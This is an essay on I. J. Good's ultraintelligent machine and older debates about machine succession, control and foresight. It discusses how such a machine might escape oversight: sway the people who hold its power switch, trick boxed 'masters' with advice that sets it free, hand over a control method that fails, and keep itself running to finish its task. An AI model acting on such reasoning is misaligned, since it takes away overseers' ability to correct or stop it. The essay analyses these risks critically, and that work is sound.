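#### Whether machines would want anything

Clarke thought the idea of malevolent machines absurd. In the text that Arsov reproduces, he wrote that people who imagine such machines are projecting their own aggressive instincts, "inherited from the jungle", and that higher intelligence brings greater cooperativeness. His point about instincts is sound. Animals evolved hunger, fear and aggression because those without them left fewer descendants, and an engineer need not build any of these into a machine.

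His claim about cooperation is much weaker. People cooperate with one another more than most animals do, and this has helped them take land from other species. Machines could cooperate perfectly with one another and still leave people with nothing.

Wilks similarly objected that Bostrom, who fears superintelligence, never explains why a machine's values should be hostile to people. He suggested that a machine might instead feel about humanity as religious people feel about their creator. That is possible, but religious people usually believe that their creator is wiser and more powerful than they are. An ultraintelligent machine would know that the opposite was true of its makers, so its feelings about them, if any, might be more like ours about remote ancestors.

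Wilks also dismissed Bostrom's example of a machine that uses up all the earth's resources to make paperclips, finding it no more plausible than the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. But like the homing missile in Good (1962), such a machine could harm people without hating them or wanting anything in the ordinary sense. It could deprive them of material because its task required more and more of it. A machine with a limited task, such as translating a library, might instead use very few resources and then stop.

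Competition is more likely if machines reproduce. If many machines copy themselves with small variations, those that obtain more energy and metal will make more copies, and their descendants will outnumber the rest. This can happen even if the machines, like bacteria, have no desires. But as Butler observed, as long as people choose which machines to build, the ones that survive are those useful to people. The argument from evolution is therefore much stronger for a population of machines that reproduce on their own than for a single machine that people build and maintain. Good's first ultraintelligent machine would be of the second kind, at least initially.

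### Whether replacement would be bad

Butler and Clarke had opposite feelings about being replaced, but Good tried to compare the alternatives. In the passage from his 1970 paper that lukeprog quotes, he supposed that people had died out and machines carried on without them. The machines' society might be complex and interesting, but it would apparently be pointless, with "no one there to be interested". If machines cannot be conscious, he wrote, there would be "only a zombie world", in which nobody feels anything. He gave that world a utility, or value, of zero.

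He then compared the zombie world with human societies in which most people had lived in misery and degradation while a few lived in luxury. He thought the utility of such societies was negative, so the zombie world, with a utility of zero, would be preferable.

An example shows how the calculation works. Let zero stand for a life that is neither better nor worse than no life at all for the person living it. Suppose a society has 1,000 people, of whom 990 have lives worth −1 and ten have lives worth +20. The total is

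(990 × −1) + (10 × 20) = −790

which is worse than the zombie world's zero. Good gave no figures, so these are only for illustration.

His conclusion depends on several assumptions, the most basic of which is that only conscious experience has value. If so, the machines add no value, and an earth with no life or machines would be just as good as one covered with libraries and observatories that nobody enjoys. Someone who values knowledge or culture for its own sake would say the machines' society has some value. Moravec, who wanted human culture to survive even without human genes, might be one such person.

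Good also assumed that we can add up happiness and misery across people, which can produce results he might not have liked. If the 990 poor people in the example have lives worth −0.1 instead of −1, the total becomes +101. The society now counts as good because ten people are extremely comfortable, although life is worse than nothing for 99% of the population. Anyone who thinks that luxury for a few people cannot make up for misery among the rest will judge more societies to be negative than Good would, and will prefer the zombie world more often.

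It is also uncertain how many human societies had a negative value. Most people in poor and unequal societies tried hard to stay alive, which is some evidence that they thought life worth having. The evidence is not conclusive, because miserable people can also try to stay alive out of instinct, religion or duty to their children.

Even if Good was right about the worst societies, he compared the zombie world with only one part of human history. People deciding whether to risk extinction need to compare it with the whole of the human future. Suppose that future will be worth either +100 or −50, and let p be the chance that it will turn out well. Its expected value is

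100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

which is above zero whenever p is more than one in three. A person who thinks the chances are better than that should prefer the human future to the zombie world, while agreeing with everything Good wrote about societies in misery. People can also reform a bad society, whereas nobody can reform extinction. A century of misery followed by many good ones may have a high total.

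The calculation also leaves out how the human race would end. A population that slowly shrinks because couples want fewer children suffers much less than one that a machine kills, although both die out. Good may have left this out because he was comparing two settled states of the world, but anyone choosing between them would have to live through the transition.

#### If the machines are conscious

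Good's figure of zero for the value of a machine society holds only if machines cannot be conscious, and he was not sure of that. In 1962 he had written that they might turn out to have feelings, and Clarke mentioned in Playboy a paper by Good called "Can an Android Feel Pain?" If machines can feel, their society could have any value.

Conscious machines might be very happy. Butler imagined machines whose minds would be "in a state of perpetual calm", free from envy, guilt and sorrow. Suppose eight billion conscious machines with lives worth +2 each could replace four billion people with lives worth +1 each. The total would rise from 4 billion to 16 billion, so by Good's method replacing the people would be an improvement, even though they were happy. Most people would reject this conclusion if replacement meant killing the existing population. They could consistently argue that those already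 alive have a claim not to be killed, however happy their successors would be. This objection has less force if people die out by choice.

The machines' society could also be terrible. A few machines might live well while billions suffered, and Good's judgement on unequal human societies would apply to theirs too. Such a world would be worse than a world of unconscious machines. Replacing people with conscious machines is therefore a much bigger gamble than replacing them with unconscious ones.

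People might also have to decide without knowing whether the machines were conscious, since a machine could presumably discuss its feelings without having any. If the society worth 16 billion has only a 25% chance of being conscious, its expected value is 4 billion, the same as that of the happy human population it replaces. If the chance is any smaller, replacement lowers the expected total, even without counting any harm done to people in the process.

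Good's comparison does not cover people who survive after losing control or their economic use. They might be happy, but they would lose self-government or a sense of purpose. Clarke thought that boredom would replace war and hunger as their greatest enemy. In Playboy, he proposed educating the whole human race to the level of the average college graduate within fifty years, because he believed that truly educated people are never bored. He also expected people to keep playing chess after computers became unbeatable, and they have. But most people do not play games for a living, and many would find it harder to take pride in work that a machine could do better in a second.

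### Accepting succession or preventing it

Clarke saw no reason to resist replacement. He accepted that most people would find it bleak to end as a "pampered specimen" in a museum as big as the earth, but he did not share the feeling. In the chapter that Arsov reproduces, he asked, "No individual exists for ever; why should we expect our species to be immortal?" He borrowed Nietzsche's image of man as a rope stretched across an abyss between the animal and the superhuman, and thought this would be a noble purpose to have served.

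Humanity's eventual end is a reason not to be shocked when it comes, but it does not justify causing it, just as the fact that everyone dies does not justify murder. Clarke's more important claim is that the successors would make up for the loss. If only conscious lives have value, this requires the machines to be conscious. In Playboy he quoted Minsky's expectation that machines would, as they improved, show "all the phenomena associated with" consciousness and intuition. But a machine could show all the outward signs and feel nothing, and replacing humanity with such machines would lead to Good's zombie world.

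Butler made a similar forecast but reached the opposite conclusion. He called for "war to the death" against the machines and wanted well-wishers of the human race to destroy every one of them. Yet he had just written that people would probably be better off as the machines' domestic animals, so he must have objected to servitude itself and not to its effect on happiness. In *Erewhon* (1872), a fictional writer who opposes machines complains that many people are ready to accept such a dishonourable future because they would be well looked after. Clarke and Butler disagreed less about what would happen than about whether comfort and a distinguished successor would make that future acceptable.

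Butler's remedy would have been a catastrophe, because without ploughs, pumps, mills and ships, a large part of the population of 1863 would have starved. He anticipated the objection that people could not do without machines, and answered that this would only prove they were already slaves. His answer confuses dependence with control. People depend on wheat without being controlled by it. Dependence becomes servitude only when the thing people depend on, or its owner, can use their need to make them obey.

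Butler may not have meant the claim literally. The people of *Erewhon* have destroyed most of their machines, and some reviewers thought the chapters about this were mocking Darwin. Butler denied it in the preface to the second edition, calling the chapters an example of the "specious misuse of analogy" aimed at a different book. This is a good reason not to treat him as an earnest campaigner against machines. But his observations about human choice and mutual dependence are still worth answering, because they can be right even if he was writing satire.

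Lem thought that refusing to build greater minds would also lead to disaster. According to Nautilus, he argued in *Summa Technologiae* that technology at first stabilizes a society by protecting it from epidemics, famines, earthquakes and asteroids. Each advance also makes further advances easier. Eventually science produces more information than human brains can interpret, and the society can no longer steer itself. To avoid decay it must automate thinking, so people can keep control of their fate only by giving up their agency to far more powerful minds.

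This is less contradictory than it sounds, because a patient who chooses an operation also gives up control for a while to stay alive. But a patient expects to regain control, and Lem's people might not. His argument also assumes that a society cannot stop at a level of technology it can manage. The essay in Nautilus observes that Lem acknowledged that stagnation was possible but could hardly bear to consider it. If a slower or poorer civilisation could remain stable, people could refuse to create their successors without falling into decay or destroying all their machines.

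## Whether the machine would stay under human control

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by its abilities, but whether it saved people or displaced them would depend largely on who or what directed it. A machine clever enough to stop any plague would also be clever enough to start one. If people can set its aims, check its work and stop it, they can use it against whatever threatens them, as the survival claim requires. Otherwise, its abilities support the replacement claim.

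Human control would only partly settle whether the machine saved or replaced the human race. An obedient machine could still put everyone out of work, and its owner could order it to attack everybody else. People could also lose control to a machine that treated them kindly, as Butler expected. But their safety would then depend entirely on the machine's aims, because they could no longer correct a mistake.

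### Good's proviso

In 1965 Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is circular, because people who did not know how to control the machine would need its advice, but they could trust that advice only if the machine was already inclined to help them. A machine that was not docile might refuse to answer or, worse, give them a method that did not work and so lead them to believe they were safe.

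There are ways to weaken the circle. A machine might be docile at first and become less so as it learns or redesigns itself, in which case its early advice could help people keep it docile. People might also be able to check advice they could not have thought of, as a student can follow a proof they could not have found, unless the advice was too long or subtle for anyone to check. Or they could first ask a less capable machine, although a method that controls a weaker machine may not control a stronger one.

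All of these depend on some initial docility, which people have to supply without the machine's help and then preserve through the intelligence explosion. In Chalmers's example, it took 49 generations of machines to reach superintelligence. If each generation has a 99% chance of making a successor as docile as itself, and docility never returns once lost, the chance that the last machine is docile is 0.99⁴⁹, or about 61%.

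Many people know Good's sentence without its condition, which makes it read as a promise rather than a conditional statement. Barrat observed that writers frequently omit the condition. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* and the collection of Good's sayings on organism.earth, for example, both put a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make". MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the dangers of advanced AI, so the omission does not necessarily show indifference to control.

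Good himself left out the proviso later in the paper, when he wrote that someone would more probably than not build the machine within the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention people need to make. If the proviso still applied, he must have thought the machine was more likely than not to be docile, though he gave no argument for this.

#### Vinge's criticism

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's proviso in full but thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. He wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or ...".

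Vinge's comparison with rabbits is a useful reminder that more intelligent creatures rarely serve less intelligent ones. But unlike rabbits, which did not design people, the makers of the first ultraintelligent machine would have at least some choice about its aims. The comparison would fit better after many generations of machines had designed their own successors.

Vinge had stronger arguments against particular methods of control. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed surrounding superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Each hour that passed for the masters would give the prisoner about 114 years to think. He thought the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" over several years of the prisoner's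 own time that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

The masters could protect themselves by ignoring the prisoner's advice, but they would then have little use for the prisoner. Likewise, Good's machine cannot rescue anyone unless people act on its advice. They might limit it to questions whose answers they can check. This would probably be safer, but it would exclude some of the problems they most need help with.

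Vinge also doubted that designers could build rules of conduct into the machine. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less capable than a machine without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous version.

### Wiener on speed and purpose

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised the problem of control five years before Good's proviso. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. People took this to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener thought machines could go beyond some of their designers' limitations,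 and that this made them both effective and dangerous.

His evidence came from programs that played draughts. The simplest game-playing program gives fixed weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move, and picks the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games, work out which weights best fit the wins, and adopt them. After 10 to 20 hours, such a program could beat the person who had written it, though it was still clumsy at finishing off a game.

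Wiener concluded that these programs escaped from the "completely effective control" of their makers. He exaggerated, because a programmer who is losing at draughts can still switch off the computer. But the example supports his narrower claim that a programmer may not understand what a program is doing while there is still time to intervene. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but he worried that this might take them longer than the machine needed to finish its task.

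He compared the danger to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient may have healthy muscles but be unable to stand, because the body gives no information about its own position. In the same way, people may be able to turn a machine off but not know until too late that they should.

The other danger was a badly stated purpose. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. The owner could go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Speed was not the main problem, since he had months to notice the surplus. His mistake was asking for bottles when he wanted profits. Wiener found the same mistake in old stories about wishes. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son.

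Norbert Wiener thought that learning machines might well come to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train them on real wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. They would have to learn from war games, as officers do. If the rules for scoring the game differed from what the country really wanted, a machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

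A machine's speed and a wrong purpose make each other more dangerous. People can stop a slow machine once they notice that its purpose is wrong, and they have less need to stop a fast one if its purpose is right. Wiener therefore advised that anyone who starts a machine too fast to correct "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want.

Wiener also compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but he wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His example was the clever Greek philosopher who must often have dominated the less intelligent Roman who owned him. If Wiener was right, Good's proviso is close to a contradiction, because it requires a machine that is both docile and more intelligent than anyone.

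The comparison is only partly convincing. A slave has wants that his owner did not choose, and a machine need not have any. But the more intelligent a servant is, the more an owner leaves to the servant's judgement, and a less intelligent owner may be unable to tell whether that judgement is sound. This problem would remain even if the servant were perfectly loyal.

In his later book *God & Golem, Inc.*, quoted by The Marginalian (2019), Wiener wrote that machines might help us, but "at the cost of supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence". He thought that better machines would require people to think harder about what they wanted, while Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would relieve people of the need to invent.

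### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written the best-known learning program for draughts, replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In extracts published in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from an occasional malfunction, he wrote, nothing comes out of it that someone has not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer has specified. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

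Samuel's reply is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to rebel out of resentment or ambition, like the robots in Čapek's play. He also rightly holds people responsible for what machines do. If a factory makes too many bottles, the fault lies with whoever programmed it or failed to watch it.

But Wiener's main argument does not require a machine to have a will. His bottle factory ruins its owner by doing what its program specifies, which is consistent with Samuel's account of how machines work. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true in the sense that the program and its data cause everything the machine does, but the programmer may still be unable to foresee the results. Someone can know Euclid's axioms without knowing the theorems that follow from them. Samuel gave his program the rules of draughts and a method of learning, and it learned to play well enough to beat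 him.

Samuel concedes much of what Wiener's argument needed when he allows for "subsidiary intentions," which a machine derives from its programmer's instructions. If a programmer tells a factory to make as many bottles as possible, it might buy up all the glass in the country. That would follow from the instruction but conflict with what the programmer wanted.

Samuel's view was common. *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine feature that also contains an interview with Wiener, reports that a Dr Fano compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but which nobody would think of banning. The comparison fits deliberate misuse, but it fits Wiener's factory less well because a knife stops cutting when its owner puts it down.

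Samuel held to his opinion for at least twenty years. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In drafts of a commentary on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later worries as an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as "largely unjustified". He told the mathematician who had asked for the commentary that he disagreed with Wiener so much that he found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review.

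By 1981 computers had done a great deal of good and had not taken control of anything important. This is fair evidence against an early catastrophe but weak evidence about ultraintelligent machines, because no computer of 1981 was close to ultraintelligent and because Samuel himself expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought they could not do.

Wiener and Samuel agreed more than Samuel's language suggests. Samuel approved of a passage from the early 1950s in which Wiener had written that machines threatened people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". A factory that bankrupts its owner by following a foolish instruction fits this description. The two men still disagreed about how much harm human stupidity could do through a fast machine before anyone noticed.

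### Good on the power switch and the machine's motives

Wiener's factory owner learns too late that he should stop the machine, but the machine does nothing to prevent him. Good came to think that an ultraintelligent machine might prevent people from stopping it.

Good had emphasised the machine's aims from the beginning. In his 1959 lecture, he wrote that the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". He was right to put the aim first, but "serving" is the kind of instruction that worried Wiener. lukeprog describes a 1947 story by Jack Williamson, *With Folded Hands*, in which machines ordered to serve and obey people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Serving a person could equally mean granting their wishes, keeping them healthy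 or leaving them alone, and these can conflict.

The simplest safeguard is a power switch. Turing mentioned it in 1951, and by 1970 others were recommending it. In a 1970 paper quoted by lukeprog, Good answered that "it is not as simple as that". A machine that gives advice can influence the people in charge of the switch and the public's opinion of its critics, so those in charge might never turn it off. He concluded that we must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", if possible, "just as we should with politicians".

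Good's argument assumes that the machine would have some reason to stay on. Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions can explain why, although he did not use it for this purpose. A machine told to cure malaria cannot finish if someone turns it off, so staying on would help it carry out its instructions, even if it had no will and no fear of death. Its designers might prevent the problem by including in the task a requirement to shut down when asked. They would then have to define a genuine request and make sure that the machine did not keep anyone from making one.

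The comparison with politicians is helpful because voters cannot read a politician's mind either. They judge politicians by past conduct and rely on courts, newspapers and elections to limit the damage if they judge wrongly. But these institutions work because the people who run them are about as clever as the politicians they watch. Nobody would be as clever as an ultraintelligent machine, and its good conduct while it was weak might not show how it would behave once it was powerful.

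#### An association to work out safeguards

Good therefore proposed in the 1970 paper that someone should start an association to deal with the dangers, and he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards" by 1980. He called this his main reason for raising the matter. He thought the machine's effects would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too early to consider them, even if the machine was unlikely to arrive soon.

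This is a better argument than his megakeynes calculation because it does not depend on the machine being more likely to do good than harm. Investigating safeguards can make a beneficial machine more likely to stay beneficial and can give people reason not to build a harmful one. The investigation also costs very little compared with the machine.

The proposal also offered a way out of the circle in the proviso, because people would look for the safeguards themselves before there was a machine to ask. They might not have found any, since an association in 1970 would have had to design controls for a machine that nobody yet knew how to build. It could still have compared the aims people might give a machine, or asked who should have authority to switch it off.

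The same paper mentions a plan for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation. Wiener had feared a "push-button war" in which machines pursued victory on points, while Good hoped that machines would help governments avoid war. Both possibilities depend on what people instruct the machines to achieve.

#### Asking the machine about ethics

By 1982 Good was again considering whether the machine itself might provide the answer. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, he observed that after 2,500 years philosophers were nowhere near solving their problems, and he asked whether people had to solve them before designing an adequate ethical machine. He wrote that one approach that "cannot be ruled out" was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of philosophy.

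The suggestion has some appeal. If philosophical problems are intellectual problems, an ultraintelligent machine should by definition be far better at them than any philosopher. A society that waits for philosophers to agree before it builds anything may wait forever. The machine also would not have to be a moral agent to answer the question, just as a historian can explain a religion accurately without believing in it.

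But this runs into the same circularity as Good's proviso. People could rely on the answer only if the machine was honest, and they would have to make it honest before they had the ethical theory they wanted from it. The answer would also be harder to check than a mathematical proof, which people can go through line by line. If most people found the machine's conclusion repugnant, they would have to decide whether it had discovered a moral truth or made a mistake, and they could judge only by the moral opinions they had hoped it would improve.

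A machine could correctly say what was right and still pursue a different aim. The plan therefore needs a machine safe enough to question, and then a way to give it, or its successor, the aims it recommends. Good claimed only that nobody could rule out success.

Good also proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule" that does not depend on human control. Vinge paraphrases it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors". A machine that expected a more intelligent successor might follow the rule in the hope that its successor would do the same. Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, but said most of his friends did not believe it because it is so hard to explain what the superior party gains. A machine gains nothing from the rule if its kindness to people has no effect on how its successor behaves, and the most intelligent machine of all would have no superior to worry about.

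### Rival states

Cade forecast in 1966 that governments would give up control deliberately, whereas the concern so far has been that people might lose it despite trying to keep it. Each government would have to let a machine make its decisions or submit to a rival that had done so. lukeprog, who quotes the forecast, gives only the surname and the year, but the passage is probably from *Other Worlds Than Ours*, a book by the British author C. Maxwell Cade about life elsewhere in the universe.

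Cade thought that building such a machine would take a major national effort, but that a nation led by a "superior, unemotional intelligence" would quickly dominate the world. He believed this alone guaranteed that somebody would build one, if not in the West then in a country more accustomed to dictatorship. He expected the process to end in a single authority over the whole earth.

The argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The illustrative numbers in this table show how good each outcome would be for one of two rival countries.

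| The country's choice | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival hands decisions to a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people in charge | 3 | 0 |
| Hand decisions to a machine | 4 | 1 |

Each country scores one point more by handing its decisions to a machine, whatever the other does. Both therefore hand over their decisions and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept people in charge. This can happen even if neither government is foolish or trusts the other's machine.

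But each government must trust its own machine. The 4 in the table assumes that a machine in charge of a country would use its superiority for that country's benefit. If it might pursue some other purpose, its owners might value sole possession at only 2. They would then have no reason to move first, because keeping people in charge would be worth 3 as long as the rival did the same. They would still hand control to a machine if the rival did. In this case, peace is stable if each side is confident that the other will keep people in charge, and the proviso matters as much to governments as to anyone else. A government that understood Good's and Wiener's warnings would have less reason to race.

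Cade's argument also depends on machines making much better decisions than people, and on a country gaining from this before its rivals can react. A machine that was only slightly better would not force anyone to give up control. Governments could let a machine recommend policies and keep the final decision. But if the machine was usually right and delay was harmful, officials would have a growing incentive to approve its recommendations without examining them, and human control would become a formality.

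Vinge made a broader version of the argument in 1993. He thought automation's economic, military and even artistic advantages were so compelling that banning it would merely ensure that someone else got it first. That is too strong as a general rule, because rivals sometimes give up an advantage when each can see that the other has done so. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could detect a test from a distance. An agreement to keep people in charge of national policy would be much harder to verify, because a foreign observer can see what a government decides but not whether a minister or a machine decided it.

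## The claim that no human can predict the machine's impact

Lukasiewicz doubted that anyone could forecast what an ultraintelligent machine would do to the world. In the 1974 passage that lukeprog reproduces, he called such a prediction "unlikely", which is weaker than the claim that no human can make one, and he gave no argument for either. Cade could make his forecast without knowing what the machines would think, because it was about rival governments.

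### The ignorance explosion

His reasons probably come from his theory that science was outgrowing the people who produce it. Lukasiewicz (1994) devoted a chapter of *The Ignorance Explosion* to this theory. The chapter's headings suggest an argument that moves from human intellectual capacity and the growth of science, through specialization, complexity and the obsolescence of information, to "the vanishing grasp".

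Good estimated that a person can learn at most about ten million statements in a lifetime. Around 1960, the historian Derek de Solla Price estimated that the scientific literature was doubling about every 15 years. If a scientist can master a whole field today and the field doubles every 15 years, an equally able scientist will be able to master half of it 15 years from now, a sixteenth after 60 years and about a thousandth after 150 years.

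Scientists cope by specializing. Torres (2010), in *Will cognitive enhancement technology make us dumber?*, quotes the idea that three hundred years ago one learned person could know "everything worth knowing", and as late as the 1940s could know a whole field such as psychology, but that nobody can now master even a significant fraction of one small area. The trend is real, at least within science, but this account overstates how much one person used to know. A scholar of 1700 could not build a ship or smelt iron, and could claim to know everything worth knowing only by leaving out most of what other people knew.

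Knowledge also goes out of date. The Marginalian quotes the writer Samuel Arbesman on the librarians of the 1970s, who wanted to know how quickly books and articles became obsolete so that they could decide which ones to discard. Obsolescence also limits what one person can know. Suppose a scientist reads 100 papers a year and never forgets any of them, but half of what the papers contain becomes obsolete every ten years. The scientist's stock of current knowledge will level off at

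100 × 10 / 0.693 ≈ 1,440 papers

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If knowledge starts to go out of date twice as fast, the limit falls to about 720 papers, although the scientist is reading as much as before.

UIA's *Quantitative limit to societal learning*, an entry in an encyclopedia of world problems, uses "ignorance" in an unusual sense when it argues that each new piece of knowledge increases the ignorance of everyone who cannot absorb it. If one person in a village of ten learns a new fact, that counts as nine new cases of ignorance. But the other nine did not know the fact before it was discovered either. They are no worse off unless they have to make a decision that depends on it.

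Forecasting the impact of an ultraintelligent machine draws on computing, economics, military strategy, psychology and biology, and no one person has mastered them all. Smithson remarked in 1989 that even specialists are struggling within their own fields. Faber quotes him in a discussion of environmental problems and adds that more knowledge can sometimes make a solution harder to find.

The last heading in Lukasiewicz's chapter, "Superhumans and superscience", follows headings on new tools and on future limitations, so he may have been considering superhuman intelligence as a remedy for the ignorance explosion. A machine with a large enough memory could hold all of science at once and find connections that no specialist would notice. But it would also produce science of its own, which would make human ignorance much worse even if the machine could keep up. If science doubled every 18 months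 instead of every 15 years, the share that a person could master would fall to a thousandth of its starting level in 15 years instead of 150.

This theory explains why no individual is likely to foresee the machine's impact, but it does not rule out that a group could, since a thousand specialists can divide a large problem among themselves. In *Human intelligence*, Boudry (2019) asks whether science has reached the limits of the human mind, given that physicists still cannot unify relativity with quantum mechanics. He doubts that it has, because people extend their minds with instruments, mathematics and collaboration. To show that no human can predict the machine's impact, one must show that the problem is one people cannot solve even by working together.

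### Good, Lem and Vinge on the limits of foresight

In 1965 Good asked who he was to guess what principles later machines would use, and in his paper's conclusions he expected the intelligence explosion to transform society in an "unimaginable way". He was more confident about the first ultraintelligent machine, because people would design it and he thought his subassembly theory would partly explain its behaviour. He still made several forecasts about the transformed society, such as that people might become redundant. He also valued the machine at a megakeynes, which is surprisingly definite for a change he called unimaginable, although he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative.

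Lem expected the difficulty to begin earlier, with the first machine. In a 1964 passage that nworbmot quotes, he suggested that people could treat an amplifier of intelligence as a "black box", a device whose workings they do not know because they care only about its output. He argued that such a device is possible because people are black boxes themselves. The human brain evolved without anyone planning or understanding it, and people use their brains without knowing how they work.

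Lem also imagined a giant gramophone that holds a hundred trillion recorded answers to all possible questions. It understands nothing and cannot follow a conversation that refers back to earlier questions. Its designer gradually adds abilities, such as drawing inferences and recognising the same content in different words, until it has become an ordinary intelligent machine. The designer cannot single out any change as the one that made the machine begin to think. If Lem was right, people might build an intelligent machine without knowing exactly when they had done so, which would make its effects very hard to forecast.

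People can often predict what something will do without knowing how it works. A dog's owner knows nothing about the dog's neurons but knows that it will run to the door when the bell rings, because it has done so many times. Past behaviour is a good guide as long as new situations resemble the old ones, so it is unreliable for a machine that has just acquired powers it did not have when people were observing it.

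Lem wrote that people should expect problems and dangers "that we cannot even imagine today". In the same passage he predicted that thinking machines would not revolt against humanity, because he thought this fear came from imagining machines as people. That reasoning rules out one human motive for harm, but it can't support a general forecast of safety if some dangers are beyond imagining. In *Summa Technologiae*, Lem described his method as guessing and deducing from premises already known, which is a reasonable way to find some possibilities but can't show that none are missing.

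Vinge thought that humans could not foresee what would follow the creation of intelligence greater than their own. In a 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, he called this a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". *Technological singularity* makes a similar comparison with a black hole's event horizon, from behind which no light can escape. It adds that Vinge would not count even radical technological change as a true singularity unless it involved superintelligence.

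Vinge's comparison to a black hole allows for more knowledge than he may have intended. An astronomer can measure a black hole's mass and spin despite being unable to see past its event horizon. A person might likewise know a few general facts about a world of ultraintelligent machines without being able to follow anything that happened in it.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge called the singularity a point "where our models must be discarded". Some of his evidence came from writers of realistic science fiction, whose job was to work out everything technology might do. They had once set their more extravagant fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and it was close. This is weak evidence about forecasting, because a forecaster may only need to predict whether anyone will survive, which requires less detail than a novelist's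 characters, motives and plot.

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work as it approached. These predictions are about a world that people still run, so they are consistent with his claim that no human can predict what follows the singularity. But he also predicted "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", which is about what follows. He said he had only analogies to offer for life after the singularity, and he described human extinction as one possibility.

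He thought that the best guesses would come from imagining "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind than ours. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human one but runs much faster. The claim that no human can predict the machine's impact is more plausible for a strongly superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman one would presumably want and fear much the same things as people do, so its masters could guess roughly what it was planning even if they could not keep up with it.

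### The argument in steps

None of these authors set out the argument for the unpredictability claim in full. A version that fits what they wrote is:

1. Planning is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at it.
2. Anyone who could foresee exactly which plans the machine would choose could choose those plans too, and so could plan as well as the machine.
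3. Nobody can therefore foresee the machine's exact plans.
4. The machine's impact on humanity depends on its plans.
5. Nobody can therefore foresee its impact.

The premise that foreseeing a plan takes as much skill as making it is mostly right, but it has exceptions. A beginner can often foresee that a chess grandmaster will recapture a queen, because the move is obvious. People may also know the machine's plan because it has told them, although they would have to trust the machine.

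People can also use tools to make predictions. A spectator with a strong chess program can predict many of a grandmaster's moves without being any good at chess. Vinge recommended teams of people and computers for chess tournaments and much else, hoping that they might achieve more than either could alone. But a tool that could reliably predict an ultraintelligent machine's plans would need to plan about as well as the machine, so people would not understand the tool either.

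With these exceptions, it is fair to conclude that people could not foresee most of the machine's difficult plans. They might still foresee its impact, because many different plans can have the same result. Suppose the machine has 1,000 plans to choose from, all equally likely as far as anyone can tell, and 990 of them would put most people out of work. An observer would have one chance in 1,000 of guessing the plan but should be 99% confident of mass unemployment.

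A defender of the argument can reply that people can only count the plans they have thought of. The machine may choose a plan outside the 1,000, and nobody knows what proportion of those other plans would cause unemployment. This is a good reply to anyone who forecasts by listing plans, but a forecaster who has another way to judge the result does not need the list.

### Chess

Chess players have such a method. Arpad Elo's rating system, which chess federations use, turns the difference between two players' ratings into a forecast of the score. If one player's rating is higher by d points, that player should expect to win this share of the points:

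E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. If d is 400, E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the stronger player should score about 91 points in a match of 100 games. If d is 800, E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so the stronger player should score about 99.

A spectator who knows the players' ratings can forecast the winner without understanding chess. Predicting the moves is much harder. Even someone who guessed each of the winner's moves correctly nine times out of ten would have only about a 1.5% chance of getting all 40 right in a 40-move game (0.9⁴⁰). As the gap in skill widens, the weaker player finds it harder to predict the stronger player's moves but easier to predict the result.

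Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an everyday example in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. A friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict which way the friend will go at any junction, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport, because he knows where the friend wants to go and believes that the friend knows the way.

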